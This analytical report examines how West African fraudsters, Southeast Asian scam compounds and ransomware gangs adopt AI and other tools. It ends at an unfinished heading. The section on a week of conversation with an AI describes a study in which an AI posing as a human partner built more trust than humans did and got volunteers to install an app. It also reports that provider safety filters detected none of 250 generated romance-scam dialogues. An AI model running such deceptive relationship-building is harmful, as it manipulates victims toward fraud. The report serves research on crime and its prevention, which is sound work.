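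Romance fraud can supply BEC offenders with the bank accounts they need in the names of real people. *Laundering Love*, a study of romance scam victims who became money mules, quotes an offender who assured a victim that stolen money was "legit money". In another of the American cases, a woman unknowingly passed almost $290,000 through her accounts for people in Ghana, and her bank held her liable for about $219,000. An offender who already controls such victims has less need to recruit professional mules.

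The move into BEC therefore seems to have depended more on choosing targets and handling money than on technical skill. An imitation email address is easy to set up, and a phishing kit can collect the password for a real one. It is harder to find an account that can receive several hundred thousand dollars without alarming a bank. The attempt on the Senegalese petroleum company failed at this step.

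Some BEC does need more skill. Hustle kingdoms also teach hacking, so some offenders evidently think it worth learning. Malwarebytes' *Romance scammer given 25 years of alone time* describes a man who may have searched through companies' networks and emails to map their business relationships before the fraud. But he did not work alone either, and courts convicted at least five other people of conspiring to launder the money.

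### AI in West African fraud by 2026

Much of what officials and security firms have published about AI in African fraud warns about it without showing that offenders use it. INTERPOL writes that rented criminal tools let "even low-skill actors" carry out high-impact attacks, but the statement covers the whole continent and rented tools of every kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* repeats INTERPOL's doubtful 55 per cent figure and cites 600,000 sextortion attempts recorded by TrendAI, a count that does not measure AI use. Nwafor reports that 80 per cent of the EFCC officers in a survey thought AI made cybercrime harder to investigate, which does not show how many offenders use it. Ajibade states that AI is amplifying advance-fee fraud, but bases this on earlier publications and not on the study's own survey and interviews.

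Tutorials are better evidence, because they show that offenders can easily learn to use AI. Kankaala found an influencer, Format Boy, teaching Yahoo Boys on YouTube how to use deepfake filters in video calls. Frank on Fraud's *Yahoo Boy Reveals His Deepfake AI Scam Secrets* describes a channel, apparently linked to Format Boy, that released more than ten videos about AI and voice cloning in a month. Free videos suit a trade in which people learn by watching and copying. But many viewers may never use the techniques, and the people making the tutorials may want an audience or customers for software.

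A few journalists have found offenders who do use AI. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Young men who set up international romance scams have evolved* describes a 20-year-old Nigerian who poses as a woman using AI-generated photographs. The AI can make the woman smile or touch her nose with two fingers, which would help if a victim asked for a particular pose as proof that she was real. AI Incident Database's *Yahoo Boys Allegedly Employ Real-Time Deepfake Technology in Romance Scams* cites a WIRED report of a video call in which an offender used a deepfake to appear as another man. These accounts show that some offenders use these tools, but not how many.

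Accounts from victims support the same conclusion. Nwafor describes a British widow who lost more than £150,000 to someone posing as an American general. The offender, later traced to Lagos, used ChatGPT to write messages and a voice-cloning app to imitate an American accent. A Frenchwoman lost €830,000 to people who posed as Brad Pitt with AI-generated pictures and videos, a fraud that Kankaala attributes to Yahoo Boys. These cases don't show whether the victims would have paid without the AI, and romance fraudsters were taking large sums with stolen photographs long before they used it.

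The studies of offenders do not show how common AI use is. Soares and Lazarus recorded their subjects' phones, platforms and false identities, but not whether they used AI. The Ghanaian interviewees talked about SIM cards, dating apps and software that hides a user's location, but at least one of those interviews took place in November 2022, before chatbots were widely used.

The Kumi case has the most detail on how AI might fit into a large operation, though the charges remain unproven. Prosecutors say the network ran from about April 2023 to November 2025 and that Kumi used AI-driven video to appear as invented women. Other people allegedly kept up the deception by phone and encrypted messages, while money mules in Ghana and contacts in the United States laundered millions of dollars through fake businesses and bank accounts. If the allegations are true, the network used AI to impersonate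 women on video but still relied on people for much of the communication and for moving the money.

*Ghanaian Nationals Indicted for Romance Fraud Scams* (2026) summarizes several related cases brought by the same prosecutors. By May 2026, nine defendants had pleaded guilty and received a total of about 50 years in prison, and the court had ordered one to repay more than $3.3 million. The prosecutors explain frauds worth millions of dollars without mentioning AI, though they may have left out its use.

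## Southeast Asian scam compounds: adoption by managers

A manager in a scam compound can order workers to use a new tool, which nobody in a loose West African network can do. A tool can therefore spread much faster in a compound, but only if the manager expects it to earn more than coerced labour already does.

### From online casinos to fraud

Many compounds grew out of gambling. UNODC found that illegal online casinos had diversified into fraud and into laundering money with cryptocurrency. Criminals could already use gambling to disguise where money came from by paying it into a gambling account, placing bets and making transfers, then withdrawing what was left as apparent winnings. Some compounds occupy converted casinos or stand next to working ones, while others are new buildings.

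UNODC's *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud, Underground Banking* (2024) describes how larger groups replaced scattered fraud gangs, often using hotels, casinos or technology parks as fronts. The owner of a site typically rents space to several criminal businesses. Satellite images show that KK Park, in Myanmar's Kayin State, expanded rapidly between 2019 and 2024. According to *A Wicked Problem* (2026), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), some compounds cover more than 500 acres and have their own supermarkets, restaurants and armed guards. Other operations fit into a single apartment.

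In the syndicates' favourite fraud, the offender wins a stranger's affection or friendship, then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. Weeks or months may pass before the victim pays anything, so the fraud suits a business with enough capital to keep its staff in the meantime.

### How the work is divided

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of work inside the compounds. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders included 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 more senior people such as managers, smugglers, launderers and AI specialists.

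The researchers call the stages of the fraud Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers and ask about their jobs, families and investing experience. They drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. This is the selection problem that Herley described, and compounds use workers to solve it. In the Line stage, workers send the remaining targets daily messages from an invented character, who is usually rich, attractive and self-made.

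A senior specialist takes over in the Sinker stage. The victim opens an account on a fake trading platform, sees early gains and may even withdraw some money, and then comes under pressure to invest much more. One worker whose job was to gain victims' trust told the researchers, "I do not know how they cheat the money". Because the company already passes victims from one team to another, it can automate one stage without changing the others.

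Other staff support the conversations. Recruiters attract workers with fake job adverts, trainers teach them the scripts, and in one company a "materials team" supplied photographs to match whatever a worker had told a victim. Performers appear on video when a victim insists on seeing the person they have been writing to. Technicians maintain the websites and software. Launderers typically pass the money through mules' bank accounts, convert it into cryptocurrency, move it between digital wallets and use brokers to return it to the banking system.

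Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. They found that 87 per cent of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, while the other 13 per cent handled the Sinker, money laundering, technology and overall management. The 87 per cent is a share of the staff in one division, although Gressel and colleagues apply it to scam labour in general in their summary.

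### Software or coerced labour

The workers come from 66 countries, and OHCHR reports that most were deceived about the work or the conditions. Companies charge them inflated prices for basic goods to keep them in debt, and compounds buy and sell workers. Some demand a ransom before they let a worker leave; one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. Managers can therefore profit from captive workers in ways unrelated to fraud, which they could not do with software.

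Trafficked labour costs money, including for transport across borders and bribes to officials, but insiders told Gressel and colleagues that it was cheaper than paying to run the conversations on a commercial language model through an API. The interviews ended in 2025, when API prices were already falling, so the comparison may have changed since.

Software that helps workers can also delay the adoption of software that replaces them. Suppose a chat worker costs $600 a month, including recruitment, and keeps up 30 conversations. Each conversation then costs $20 a month. If a cheap translation and drafting tool lets the same worker keep up 60, the cost falls to about $10. To be worth buying, a chatbot that works alone would then have to cost less than about $10 a month per conversation, instead of less than $20.

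Managers may care more about takings than about the cost of labour. If the Mekong industry takes $43.8 billion a year and employs 300,000 people, each worker brings in about $146,000 on average. The workforce figure is a minimum, so the true amount per worker may be lower. On these numbers, a tool that raised takings by a tenth would add $14,600 per worker, about twice the $7,200 annual cost of the worker in the example. A manager therefore has good reason to buy software that makes workers more productive, even if it replaces none of them.

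### The tools that managers adopted

Cryptocurrency came into the compounds partly through casinos and betting sites, which had adopted it to move money. By 2024, police in the region reported that the syndicates preferred Tether, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the US dollar. UNODC describes one exchange in the Mekong region that handled between $49 billion and $64 billion from 2021 to 2024, some of it for lawful customers. Cryptocurrency helped the compounds reach victims far outside Asia, because it could move money across borders quickly and many victims did not understand how cryptocurrency worked.

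The fake trading platforms needed little capital. A trafficking victim who worked in Sihanoukville, a Cambodian coastal city, told the researchers that a copy of a trading site cost a little over $200, including the source code and versions for laptops, tablets and phones. By 2024, vendors were also selling kits that imitated more complicated cryptocurrency services and emptied a victim's digital wallet once the victim connected it.

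Satellite internet let compounds operate in remote areas. Between April and June 2024, authorities in Thailand and Myanmar seized more than 80 Starlink satellite internet terminals in cases linked to online fraud. Thai police intercepted 58 of them in one operation that June. Such terminals probably became more useful in 2025, when Thailand disrupted electricity, internet and fuel supplies to compounds across the border.

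By 2024, hundreds of suppliers were advertising translation and partly automated chat to fraud operators. With translation, a worker no longer needed to share a language with the victim. Many customers combined these services with emulators, programs that imitate several phones on one computer, so that a worker could use many messaging accounts at once.

Language models became the main writing tool in 2024. Starting late that year, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI, all of whom reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies based on the conversation so far. One worker who spoke no English said, "It is all ChatGPT now." Companies also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35 per cent of the interviewees described more ambitious uses, such as generating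 different opening messages for each target or having one worker run several AI-written conversations at once.

The researchers found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the group may have come from a small number of compounds. The interviewees' accounts are good evidence that some companies had made AI part of everyday work, but they cannot show what share of all compounds had done so.

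### Why one decision reaches so many workers

Scam compounds lack several obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. A manager can try a tool with one team and compare its results with those of other teams. If the tool works, the manager can pay for it, add it to the training and punish workers who do not use it. Some companies distributed collections of successful prompts to their workers. Others strictly forbade the use of Chinese language models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

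Capital also lets syndicates employ staff to find and adapt technology. Gressel and colleagues found dedicated software teams that included AI specialists. A company without its own team can hire outside help. UNODC found sellers of face-swapping and voice-changing software offering same-day, on-site installation in several Southeast Asian countries.

One manager does not necessarily control a whole compound. A site with 10,000 workers may house dozens of separate companies, and insiders described company units of 100 to 300 staff. A syndicate that runs several companies can change the work of thousands of people with a single decision. Where companies are run separately, a tool has to spread from one to the next, although rivals in the same building can probably learn quickly what works for their neighbours.

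### A week of conversation with an AI

Whether a language model could replace a chat worker depends partly on whether people would trust it. Gressel and colleagues tested this with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, who thought they were taking part in a study of online relationships. Each volunteer texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and, unknown to the volunteer, the other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

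Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. The human partners had received six hours of training. The AI system sent short, informal messages after realistic delays, kept summaries of earlier conversations and sometimes wrote first after a long silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human. Its overall trust score was statistically significantly higher (p = 0.007), as were its scores for emotional trust and feelings of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and trust in online conversation, but not significantly. The volunteers sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. When the partners asked them to install the apps, 46 per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human.

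Those percentages correspond to about ten people and about four. With so few volunteers, the gap would be significant at the 5 per cent level in a standard test for paired data only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The requests also differed: the human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier and claimed to have helped improve. Some volunteers may have installed the productivity app because it seemed more useful.

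Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a compound. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. The trial lasted only a week, while a fraud may take months, and ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 who finished correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but some volunteers may have suspected it earlier and seen no reason to object.

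The human partners were also a weaker comparison than real scammers, who had more experience and by then were using ChatGPT to write their replies. To measure the uplift from full automation, a trial would have to compare an AI working alone with an experienced worker who uses AI. But both models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better.

The researchers also generated 250 week-long romance scam dialogues and ran them through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the filters identified a scam, and every alert was a false alarm about a harmless message. By contrast, Meta's filter flagged 97.6 per cent of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats. Filters have little to detect in a friendly conversation until somebody mentions money, and by then a human specialist has usually taken over.

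### What faster conversation would gain

The bottleneck formula shows how much a company could gain from automating conversation. If 87 per cent of the work becomes g times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.13 + 0.87/g). In a division of 300 people, 261 would work on conversations and 39 on everything else. The table shows the results if the company keeps all its staff, and how many people it would need to maintain its old output.

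| Speed of conversation work | Output with 300 staff | Staff needed for the old output |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.8 times | 170 |
| Five times as fast | 3.3 times | 91 |
| Ten times as fast | 4.6 times | 65 |
| Instant | 7.7 times | 39 |

The second column assumes that chat workers can move to the remaining jobs once AI has saved them time, but managers reserve the Sinker for their most skilled people because one mistake can waste weeks of conversation. If those specialists are already busy, sending them three times as many victims will not triple the company's income unless it first trains or hires more specialists.

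A company that cannot find more specialists could still use AI to reduce its staff, as in the third column. It would probably save less money than the fall in headcount suggests, because a trafficked chat worker costs less than a specialist or a senior manager. The calculation also assumes that each person does the same amount of work, which we cannot confirm from headcount alone. Even so, conversation's 87 per cent share of the work is much larger than coding's share in most cybercrime, so conversation is where AI could change a compound most.

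### What UNODC's figures measure

UNODC analysts searched Telegram markets and forums that served criminals in Southeast Asia, and found that mentions of deepfakes rose by more than 600 per cent between February and July 2024. The figure has been widely repeated, sometimes as a rise in deepfake content, which would suggest that compounds were adopting deepfakes very quickly. JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025) refers to "a 600 percent surge in AI-generated deepfake content tied to fraud", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Fraud Cost up to $37bn in Southeast Asia Last Year* likewise describes an increase in deepfake-related content.

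A few sellers posting the same advert many times could produce a sevenfold rise in mentions. The numbers were also fairly small, as UNODC's chart extends only to 2,000 mentions a month, so the count probably began below 300 across hundreds of markets and forums. The figure shows that sellers and potential buyers were talking about deepfakes much more often, but not how many compounds used them.

Use may not have risen as fast. In the same report, UNODC wrote that criminal groups still preferred human models for video calls because the face-swapping software on sale did not work well enough in real time. UNODC also found that chatbots conveyed emotion too poorly for groups to automate conversations completely. It expected both problems to disappear soon. The insiders who described routine face-swapping to Gressel and colleagues spoke in late 2024 and 2025. The software may have improved by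 then, or it may have been good enough for brief calls.

UNODC's July 2026 assessment is more recent but does not establish how much AI contributes. Fortune (2026) reports the agency's finding that criminals were using AI to steal from victims worldwide, and McPherson, writing for Reuters, lists AI, corruption and new sources of income as ways the syndicates were outpacing crackdowns. Neither article gives figures for how many groups used AI or how much more they earned with it.

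The assessment estimates 2025 losses at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, but even an exact total would not separate the effects of AI from those of more workers, more compounds and better laundering. Tabla reports that losses had at least tripled since 2023, but the earlier estimate covered a smaller area. Both estimates are also uncertain because many victims never report a fraud. For 2023, UNODC divided each country's reported losses by the share of losses it thought victims had reported, so the estimate would double if that share were 10 per cent instead of 20.

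### Whether AI is replacing workers

When Neal Jetton of INTERPOL spoke to Bloomberg in February 2026, he had seen no fall in trafficking into the compounds, but he expected one. He reasoned that using AI and bringing in fewer people would save operators the trouble of moving workers across borders and bribing officials. Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* quotes him as saying, "for the worker bees, I would see a decrease in them over time". He thought compounds would still need recruiters, coordinators, engineers and people to handle the money.

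Five months later, trafficking was still rising sharply, according to the UN's migration agency (The Straits Times, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging*, 2026). Many of the fake adverts promised well-paid jobs to educated English speakers, even though English is among the languages that AI handles best. AI may even help with recruitment. Stephanie Baroud, an INTERPOL analyst, told Bloomberg that mistakes used to give fake job adverts away, but criminals could now generate a realistic one within seconds.

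Some centres use forced labour and AI together. Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) describes an Indian man whose bosses gave him four days to make each of many victims fall in love. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees had described conversations lasting weeks or months. One man's experience cannot show that AI has shortened the fraud, but it is consistent with a company using software to demand more from its workers.

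Recruiters also still want people who can appear on video. In late October 2026, one advertised on Telegram for a model to work in Pakistan from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. for $4,000 to $5,000 a month, and for a "real model" in Vietnam. These features are typical of adverts for romance scam video calls, according to Moses Ngeth, a security analyst who has studied thousands of them (Le, 2026, *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*). If the pay is genuine, the recruiter evidently thinks face-swapping software cannot yet do the whole job. The high salary could also be bait for another trafficking victim.

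AI may still be replacing some workers. A growing industry can recruit more people even while each fraud requires less labour, and compounds need new workers after every raid. To detect this replacement, researchers would have to track the number of chat workers per victim or per dollar stolen, but there is no reliable data series for either. The evidence does show that widespread use of AI has not yet ended the demand for trafficked workers.

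### Raids, relocation and the incentive to automate

Governments put much more pressure on the compounds in 2025. In February, about 7,000 people left compounds on the Thai–Myanmar border in just over two weeks. Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July. In October, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on 146 people linked to Cambodia's Prince Holding Group, and American authorities seized bitcoin worth $14 billion. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice formed a strike force against scam centres in November. The compound it describes, in Kandal province, had been empty since January 2026.

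Other compounds survived or moved. Amnesty International counted 86 compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier (*Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*, The Straits Times, 2026). It also saw signs that large compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas, which could explain some of the increase. In August the government announced that no compounds remained, but in September the police in Phnom Penh conducted another operation against scam centres and let journalists try the image-altering AI software involved.

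Le found operators regrouping in Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan. Raids only partly explain the move abroad. Before Cambodia's crackdown began, UNODC had attributed the syndicates' global expansion partly to the natural growth of a profitable industry (*Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, Scoop, 2025).

Raids make labour more expensive because a company may lose workers before it has recovered the cost of recruiting them. Suppose the company spent $3,000 to recruit the $600-a-month worker in the earlier example and expected to spread that cost over two years. If raids or relocation cut that period to six months, the monthly cost of recruitment rises from $125 to $500, and the worker's total monthly cost rises from $600 to $975. With 60 conversations per worker, a chatbot would then save money at any price below $16.25 a conversation, compared with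 $10 before.

A chatbot also needs no dormitory, and a company can keep using it from another country. For these reasons, Gressel and colleagues expect law enforcement to push syndicates towards automation. The effect will be weaker where raids do the companies little harm. OHCHR describes complaints that some enforcement is "performative", with centres reopening or moving soon after a raid and new recruits quickly replacing the workers who left.

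Smaller sites may adopt AI differently. A company with 20 people in a rented house has fewer staff to guard and more reason to let software handle extra conversations. But it is less able to pay for AI specialists than a syndicate with hundreds of workers, so it will probably have to rent its tools.

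## Ransomware: copying rivals and renting tools

The ransomware business has no central manager, as a scam compound does, so a new method has to spread from gang to gang. Gangs can read one another's ransom notes and websites, and affiliates take methods with them when they switch to another operator's software. Krebs on Security (2021), a news site about cybercrime, notes that many affiliates work with more than one operator and large numbers move to competitors when an operator suddenly shuts down.

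### A series of copied ideas

The first known ransomware, the AIDS trojan of 1989, spread on floppy disks. It made victims' files unusable and displayed a demand for $189, to be posted to a PO box in Panama. Payment by post was slow and gave the police an address to watch. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) traces the combination of malware with modern cryptography to work at Columbia University in 1995, but collecting a ransom remained awkward for almost two more decades.

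CryptoLocker removed much of that difficulty in 2013 by accepting Bitcoin alongside prepaid vouchers. Its alleged author, Evgeniy Bogachev, already controlled Gameover Zeus, a network of 500,000 to a million infected computers, and used it to spread the new program. Few imitators had such a network, but any of them could demand Bitcoin. Ransomware gangs still mostly use Bitcoin, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, whereas the scam syndicates moved to Tether. Tether's issuer can freeze coins that it links to crime, which may be one reason extortionists have stayed with Bitcoin.

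Early gangs wrote the software, broke into computers and negotiated the ransoms themselves, so their own working hours limited the number of victims. Affiliate programmes removed that limit. Locky and Cerber were among the first, and GandCrab followed with software that behaved in some of the same ways as Cerber's. Before closing in June 2019, GandCrab's operators boasted of extorting more than $2 billion in a year. Many researchers think they reopened as REvil.

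No single gang clearly started the turn to large organizations. SamSam's operators were breaking into hospitals by 2016, and other gangs soon did the same to companies. A household might pay a few hundred dollars to recover its photographs, but a company that cannot operate may pay millions. The meat processor JBS paid REvil $11 million in June 2021. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis) describes affiliates who set the ransom according to the victim's size, sometimes using financial documents they found during the attack.

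The Maze gang found an answer to backups in November 2019, when it published files stolen from Allied Universal, a security company that had not paid. A backup can restore files but cannot make a thief give up a copy. Cong and colleagues use data from DarkTracer, a site that tracked the gangs' published lists of victims, in which Maze's list begins in December 2019 and reaches 266 names within a year. (The same data date the Egregor gang to September 2019, apparently by mistake, since Egregor appeared as Maze was winding down in 2020.)

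REvil, DoppelPaymer and Conti imitated Maze within months by publishing stolen data. This was easy because Maze's leak site was public, and a gang already inside a network needed only to copy the files before locking them. By May 2021 a gang didn't need its own website, because Babuk had announced a platform where other extortionists could publish what they had stolen.

The Clop gang dropped encryption altogether in early 2021. It bought details of an unknown flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars, took data from more than 100 organizations that used the software and demanded payment from each. Coveware, which negotiates for ransomware victims, estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that nearly a quarter of them paid. Clop probably earned tens of millions of dollars, and it had run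 five such campaigns by the end of 2025.

Few gangs could afford to copy Clop's purchases, but others found cheaper ways to steal data. Silent Ransom, which targets law firms, calls employees and poses as technical support. Scattered Spider, a group of native English speakers, became known for deceiving company help desks by phone. By 2025 many gangs were using such calls, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). But theft alone had not replaced encryption, which Coveware still confirmed in nearly nine out of ten of its cases in the third quarter of 2025.

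### What an affiliate rents

Besides the malware, an operator usually supplies a payment page that gives the victim a Bitcoin address and a way to negotiate. Many operators also run a leak site. Some have added storage for stolen data and call centres that harass victims, often by hiring outside suppliers. The operator also sets the rules, such as whether affiliates may attack hospitals. In return, it charges either a commission on each ransom or a monthly fee.

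The affiliate first has to get into a network by stealing or buying passwords, exploiting software the victim has not updated, or paying an access broker, who breaks into networks and sells the access. The affiliate then has to move from the first computer to more important ones, find and copy data worth stealing, and damage the backups. The rented program locks the files only after these steps. If the victim pays, the affiliate and operator divide the ransom and each launders a share.

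Affiliates generally keep most of the ransom. Suppose an affiliate keeps 80 per cent, a common arrangement, and the victim pays $140,000, the median payment in Coveware's cases for the third quarter of 2025. The operator receives $28,000 and the affiliate $112,000. The affiliate may also have to pay someone for access. A member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15 per cent of a ransom for access to the BBC's network. On a $140,000 ransom, that would cost $21,000 and leave the affiliate $91,000 before laundering.

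Operators and affiliates cannot sue each other, so an affiliate has to trust the operator to pass on the money. Lusthaus writes in *The Cybercrime Industry* that reputation and improvised enforcement take the place of courts, but they do not always work. According to Coveware, the collapse of two of the largest operators in 2024 revealed that they had hidden deceptions and risky practices even from their own affiliates.

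Renting ransomware removed the need to write it or build a payment system, and it let people earn money from break-ins that they previously had no good way to exploit. Oosthoek and colleagues argue that it lowered the barrier to entry so far that affiliates could attack "with near zero cost", but the break-in still takes skill. In the second quarter of 2026, intruders moved from one computer to others in 76 per cent of Coveware's cases, usually by operating ordinary administrative tools by hand. Someone with money can buy the initial access, and a manual can help with the rest, but neither makes a complete beginner competent inside an unfamiliar network.

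Affiliate programmes therefore gave more help to capable intruders who could not program than to people with no skills. AI that could navigate a company's network would help these intruders much more than AI that only writes ransomware, because they still have to navigate networks themselves.

### What 13,497 payments show

Bitcoin transactions are public, so researchers can measure ransom payments once they know which addresses belong to gangs. Oosthoek and colleagues combined existing lists of addresses with reports that the public sent to Ransomwhere, their website for tracking payments. They found 13,497 payments, worth just over $101 million in total, to 87 criminal groups or individuals.

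They divided the recipients into a commodity market and an affiliate market. In the commodity market, the same person usually writes the malware and spreads it widely, each attack normally affects one device, and the price is fixed. The 71 commodity actors received 4,799 payments worth $5.5 million, or about $1,150 per payment. The 16 affiliate gangs received 8,698 payments worth $95.7 million, or about $11,000 per payment.

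Renting out software did not by itself make ransoms nearly ten times larger. Locky, which ran an affiliate programme in 2016 and 2017, accounts for 7,037 of the affiliate market's 7,160 addresses but took only $8.1 million, about $1,150 per address. The other 15 affiliate gangs took about $87.6 million through 123 addresses. The large sums came after 2019, when affiliates were attacking big organizations and threatening to publish their data. The rental model probably helped those methods spread.

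The affiliate gangs were also more careful about how they received payments. Commodity gangs often took hundreds of payments at a single address, and one address received 697. The longer version of the study, *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), finds that affiliate gangs almost always created a new address for each payment, probably to make themselves harder to trace. Locky had done this years earlier, when it was unusual.

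These totals cover only a fraction of the ransoms that victims paid. The study attributes $16.4 million to Conti over the whole study period, while Cong and colleagues cite a Chainalysis estimate of about $170 million for Conti in 2021 alone. The researchers had unusually complete data on NetWalker, the gang with the highest recorded takings. In addition, 198 addresses reported by the public account for $87 million of the total. The gap between the two markets is too large to dismiss, but its exact size depends heavily on which victims and investigators shared addresses.

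### Inside a gang that works like a firm

Conti had 457 listed victims between January 2020 and June 2021, the most of any gang in the DarkTracer data. Cong and colleagues describe the leading gangs as similar to companies, with physical offices, call centres and staff who research a victim's business before making demands. Leaks have given outsiders an unusually close view of how Conti chose its methods.

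A Conti manual that leaked in 2021 explained how to break into company networks in enough detail for inexperienced affiliates to follow. An affiliate working alone has to find out by trial and error which tools work, but Conti could have its experienced members do this and share the results with the rest. The manual also had a drawback for Conti, because rival gangs could use it for free once it leaked.

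Conti's internal chats leaked in early 2022, after the gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They show managers budgeting for commercial security products, which the gang used to check whether its malware would escape detection. This let Conti test a tool before risking an attack with it, much as a compound manager can try software on one team. Cong and colleagues also cite the chats as evidence that Conti used friendly journalists to pressure victims to pay, which required contacts rather than new software.

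The Conti chats predate capable chatbots, so they contain no decision about whether to use one. They suggest that a gang like Conti would test an AI model against the work of its own staff and quickly drop it if it was no better. But Conti was one of the richest gangs, and a small group with no testing budget might copy whatever a larger rival appeared to use.

### Seizures, sanctions and victims who refuse

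Police action has often broken up gangs without stopping the people in them. DarkSide took about $5 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, but American investigators recovered much of it. DarkSide then said that someone had seized its servers and that it was closing. Just over a month later, a new affiliate programme called BlackMatter appeared, using the same unusual encryption methods.

Sanctions gave gangs a further reason to change their names. In 2019, the US Treasury warned that it could fine anyone who paid Evil Corp, a Russian group behind several kinds of ransomware. A victim who recognized Evil Corp's software might then refuse to pay. Evil Corp renamed its software repeatedly, and in June 2021 it appeared to be passing itself off as Babuk, which could deceive victims about whom they were paying.

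Repeated disruption seems to have fragmented the business. In the DarkTracer data for 2019 to 2021, five gangs accounted for 53 per cent of 2,690 listed attacks. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest gangs accounted for less than half of the activity that the security firm Check Point observed in the third quarter of 2026. The two datasets are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. According to The Record's summary of its findings, Chainalysis thinks that many of the smaller groups use badly designed malware, so victims can undo the encryption without paying.

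Victims have hurt the gangs more directly by keeping backups and refusing to pay. Coveware's clients paid in about 85 per cent of cases in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, but in only 23 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low for the second quarter of 2026, when 15 per cent of clients paid when the criminals had only stolen data. Coveware belongs to Veeam, a backup company, and argues strongly against paying for stolen data, so its clients may be less willing to pay than other victims.

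Victims have also learned that paying may not keep stolen data secret. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a different group turned out to have kept samples and the victims' names. Double extortion depends on a promise that victims can't check, and each broken promise makes them less likely to believe the next gang.

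Total ransom payments have fallen much less than the share of victims who pay. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites Chainalysis's estimate that gangs received about $820 million in 2025, 8 per cent less than in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 figure may reach or exceed $900 million as analysts identify more payments. The 2024 total was about $890 million, so that increase would erase the fall unless analysts also revised the 2024 total upwards.

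Larger payments have made up for much of the income gangs lost when victims refused to pay. Chainalysis puts the median payment at $59,565 in 2025, up from $12,738. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) describes a similar pattern on a small scale among clients of the security firm GuidePoint. GuidePoint handled 18 negotiations in the third quarter of 2025, and half the clients paid, at an average of $240,000. A year later it handled 29, but only about six clients paid, at an average of $321,000, so the gangs received about a tenth less in total. Coveware's average for the second quarter of 2026 was much higher, at almost $1.9 million, but a few very large payments, notably to Silent Ransom, raised it well above the median of $150,000.

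Meanwhile, gangs are listing more victims than ever. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Check Point counted 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026 and GuidePoint counted 2,760. In Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, Corsin Carmichael, founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, says attackers appear to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

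The gangs' lists of victims may exaggerate the growth in attacks. As Cong and colleagues point out, gangs mostly name victims who have not paid, so a list can grow because more victims refuse. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 63 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025. If gangs listed everyone who refused and nobody else, that change would almost double the lists even if attacks did not increase. In practice, gangs also list some victims who have not yet decided whether to pay, but the 50 per cent rise in listed victims in 2025 is still poor evidence of an equal rise in attacks.

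Falling payment rates change which tools are worth buying. The affiliate in the earlier example kept $91,000 from each ransom. If 85 per cent of victims paid, an attack would bring in about $77,000 on average, but at 23 per cent it brings in about $21,000. The affiliate must find richer victims or spend less on each attack. Coveware sees some gangs, such as Akira, attacking many medium-sized companies cheaply and asking for less, while others spend more on getting into large ones. AI that made break-ins cheaper would suit Akira's approach, while gangs that target large companies would benefit from AI that imitated employees convincingly.

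### The claim that AI drove 80 per cent of attacks

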